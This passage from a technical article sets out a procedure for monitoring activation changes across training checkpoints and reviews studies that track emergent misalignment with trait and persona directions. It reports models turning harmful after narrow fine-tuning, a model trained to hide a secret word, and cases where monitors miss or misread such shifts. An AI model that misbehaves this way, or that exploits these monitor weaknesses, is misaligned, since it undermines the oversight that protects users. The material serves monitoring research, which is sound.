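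Real training is unlikely to produce changes this clean, and several may happen at once. Both probes need the same training and test inputs at every checkpoint, or differences between samples will look like changes in the model. If the retrained probe is linear, both probes could fail while the clouds still differ as $A$ and $B_3$ do, which is one reason to measure covariance as well.

### A monitoring procedure

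The following procedure uses measures from the earlier sections to follow two tasks through a run.

1. Fix the inputs before training starts. Choose perhaps 1,000 per task, matched for topic, length, format, source and final token, and keep them out of the training data. Add a control pair of tasks that the training shouldn't affect. If the control pair separates as much as the main pair, the change is probably general.
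2. Fix the layers and the token rule. Five layers spread through the middle and later parts of the network would show whether a change is local. Save checkpoints more often near the start, when activations can change quickly.
3. At every checkpoint, compute one measure based on centroids, one on covariance and one on a classifier. Reasonable choices are the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance, the subspace overlap for a fixed number of directions, and the held-out AUC of a retrained linear probe. Run the frozen probe too. Record the raw distance between centroids and the total variance, to show whether the tasks moved apart or their clouds merely shrank.
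4. Recompute the null values at every checkpoint by shuffling the task labels. Training changes how activations spread, so the value expected by chance changes as well. For subspace overlap, subtract each task's centroid before shuffling. The null value will then be close to 1, and the evidence for a difference is an overlap below it.
5. Report each measure as a change from the first checkpoint. To get an error bar, resample the inputs and use the same resampled inputs at both checkpoints, so that the peculiarities of individual prompts largely cancel.
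6. Repeat the run with several random seeds. Resampling inputs shows how precisely one model has been measured, but only repeated runs show whether the training would produce the same change again.
7. Set the threshold for an alarm on ordinary runs, which use the same model and training method on harmless data.

The threshold has to allow for the number of checkpoints. If each of 100 checkpoints had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, an ordinary run would have a 63% chance of at least one. A simple remedy is to record the largest change in each ordinary run and set the threshold at the highest of these. With 19 such runs, the largest change in a further ordinary run has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold.

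*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) defines a shift in a model's behaviour differently, as a change between one checkpoint and the next that exceeds a threshold, such as 10 percentage points. This rule works well for finding sudden changes, but a measure that fell by 2 points at each of 20 checkpoints would lose 40 points without triggering it. Comparing each checkpoint with the first is therefore safer for monitoring. The paper also suggests standard statistical methods for detecting change points, which would help to date a known shift.

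Saving the activations is cheap. For 1,000 inputs from each of two tasks, five layers and 4,096 dimensions at two bytes per number, one checkpoint needs

$$2 \times 1{,}000 \times 5 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 = 81{,}920{,}000 \text{ bytes},$$

or about 82 MB. The control pair doubles this, so 100 checkpoints take about 16 GB. Keeping every token of a forty-token prompt, instead of one vector per prompt, would multiply the total by 40.

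Storing covariance matrices instead of raw activations would not save space. A single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes 34 MB at two bytes per number, and each checkpoint would require ten of them for the two tasks. With the raw activations, researchers can also try another measure or correct a mistake after the run has finished.

### Activations as an early warning during fine-tuning

Recent work has used activations to track *emergent misalignment*, where fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This is hard to detect from the training loss, and repeatedly testing the model's behaviour takes a lot of compute.

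In 2025, Chen and colleagues used *persona vectors* to track how a model changes during training. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as malice. Projecting a later checkpoint's activations onto it shows whether the model has moved towards the trait. The projection measures drift along a chosen direction, not the separation of two tasks, though the direction comes from separating two point clouds.

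Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a monitor with seven such directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that embody it and five that contradict it, and combined each prompt with 30 questions. They computed the trait's direction once, on the original model, as the difference between the average activations for the two sets of prompts. Every 10 steps of fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts, averaged the activations and projected the average onto the seven directions. They then recorded how much each projection had changed since the start of fine-tuning, which gave seven numbers per checkpoint.

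To turn these numbers into an alarm, they fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four calibration datasets, one of them harmless mathematics. Another model graded the answers at each checkpoint. They fitted a regression that predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven numbers, and set the alarm's threshold at a predicted rate of 6%. They tested the alarm on three new datasets with three seeds each.

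The monitor missed about four of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged about five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). It did better than similar monitors built on random directions or principal components. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm at or before the checkpoint where the behaviour crossed the threshold.

The false-alarm rate is less impressive than it looks because many of the safe checkpoints were easy to classify. One of the three test datasets, a set of number sequences, was supposed to cause misalignment but didn't. Its 12 runs supply 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints, and their activations mostly moved very little. Most of the remaining safe checkpoints must come from the early stages of dangerous runs. Checkpoints from the same run also resemble one another, so the 468 checkpoints from 36 runs provide far fewer than 468 independent tests. Nghiem and colleagues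 separately compared matched harmless and harmful versions of a fourth dataset. Harmless fine-tuning could also cause substantial drift, but the pattern across the seven traits still distinguished it from harmful fine-tuning.

That pattern matters because the amount of drift is not always a reliable sign of misalignment. In two training runs of Llama 3.1 8B, the models had moved almost equally far along the main direction of drift, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. When Nghiem and colleagues updated all the weights instead of training small added matrices, drift reached its full size within 10 steps and no longer indicated how far the misalignment had progressed. They warn that a new architecture, training method or starting model may require recalibration.

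The choice of prompts affects what a monitor can detect. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared models before and after they learned a game in which they must hide a secret word. Activations shifted roughly three to five times as much on prompts from the game as on neutral prompts. A monitor should include both kinds, because prompts from the training domain are more likely to reveal a small change, while neutral prompts test whether a change has spread beyond the training data.

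Narrow fine-tuning is unusually easy to detect, which is another reason for caution. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, an AI agent tried to work out what a model had been fine-tuned on. With access to the average activation differences on unrelated text, it identified the general subject for 91% of the models. Without access to those differences, it identified the subject for 39%, even though it was allowed ten times as many queries. Ordinary chat training, which uses varied data, left little or no readable trace. The agent's advantage therefore came from the narrowness of the datasets. Nghiem and colleagues also tested their monitor on narrow datasets, so it might do considerably worse on the mixed data of a typical post-training run.

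The July 2026 study *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives the best evidence that directions chosen before training can affect its outcome. It had a model read the same response twice, with a system prompt describing first a reckless speaker and then a cautious one, and took the main directions in which the activations differed. The subspaces for writing style overlapped across domains even more than those for persona. The study notes that formal and casual wording differ in much the same way in any domain, so it compared the shared persona directions with the shared style directions and found an overlap of only 0.182.

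That is still more than a hundred times the value for random subspaces, so a change in style alone could change a persona monitor's reading. A style subspace would be a useful control.

Blocking the persona directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions left them at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model's activations produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. The model fine-tuned with the persona directions blocked also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being taught, so the intervention may have removed its ability to play any bad character. Blocking the same directions only after fine-tuning removed 36% of the misalignment. The rest may depend on other directions, which a monitor that tracks only the persona directions would miss. All these results come from one model with 14 billion parameters.

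None of these studies reports a developer monitoring task separation during production training. They track traits or general drift in open models that researchers fine-tuned for the purpose. The OLMo-7B results described earlier come closer because they track task separation through pretraining. Developers may well monitor it without publishing the results, so the lack of a report here is little evidence that they don't.
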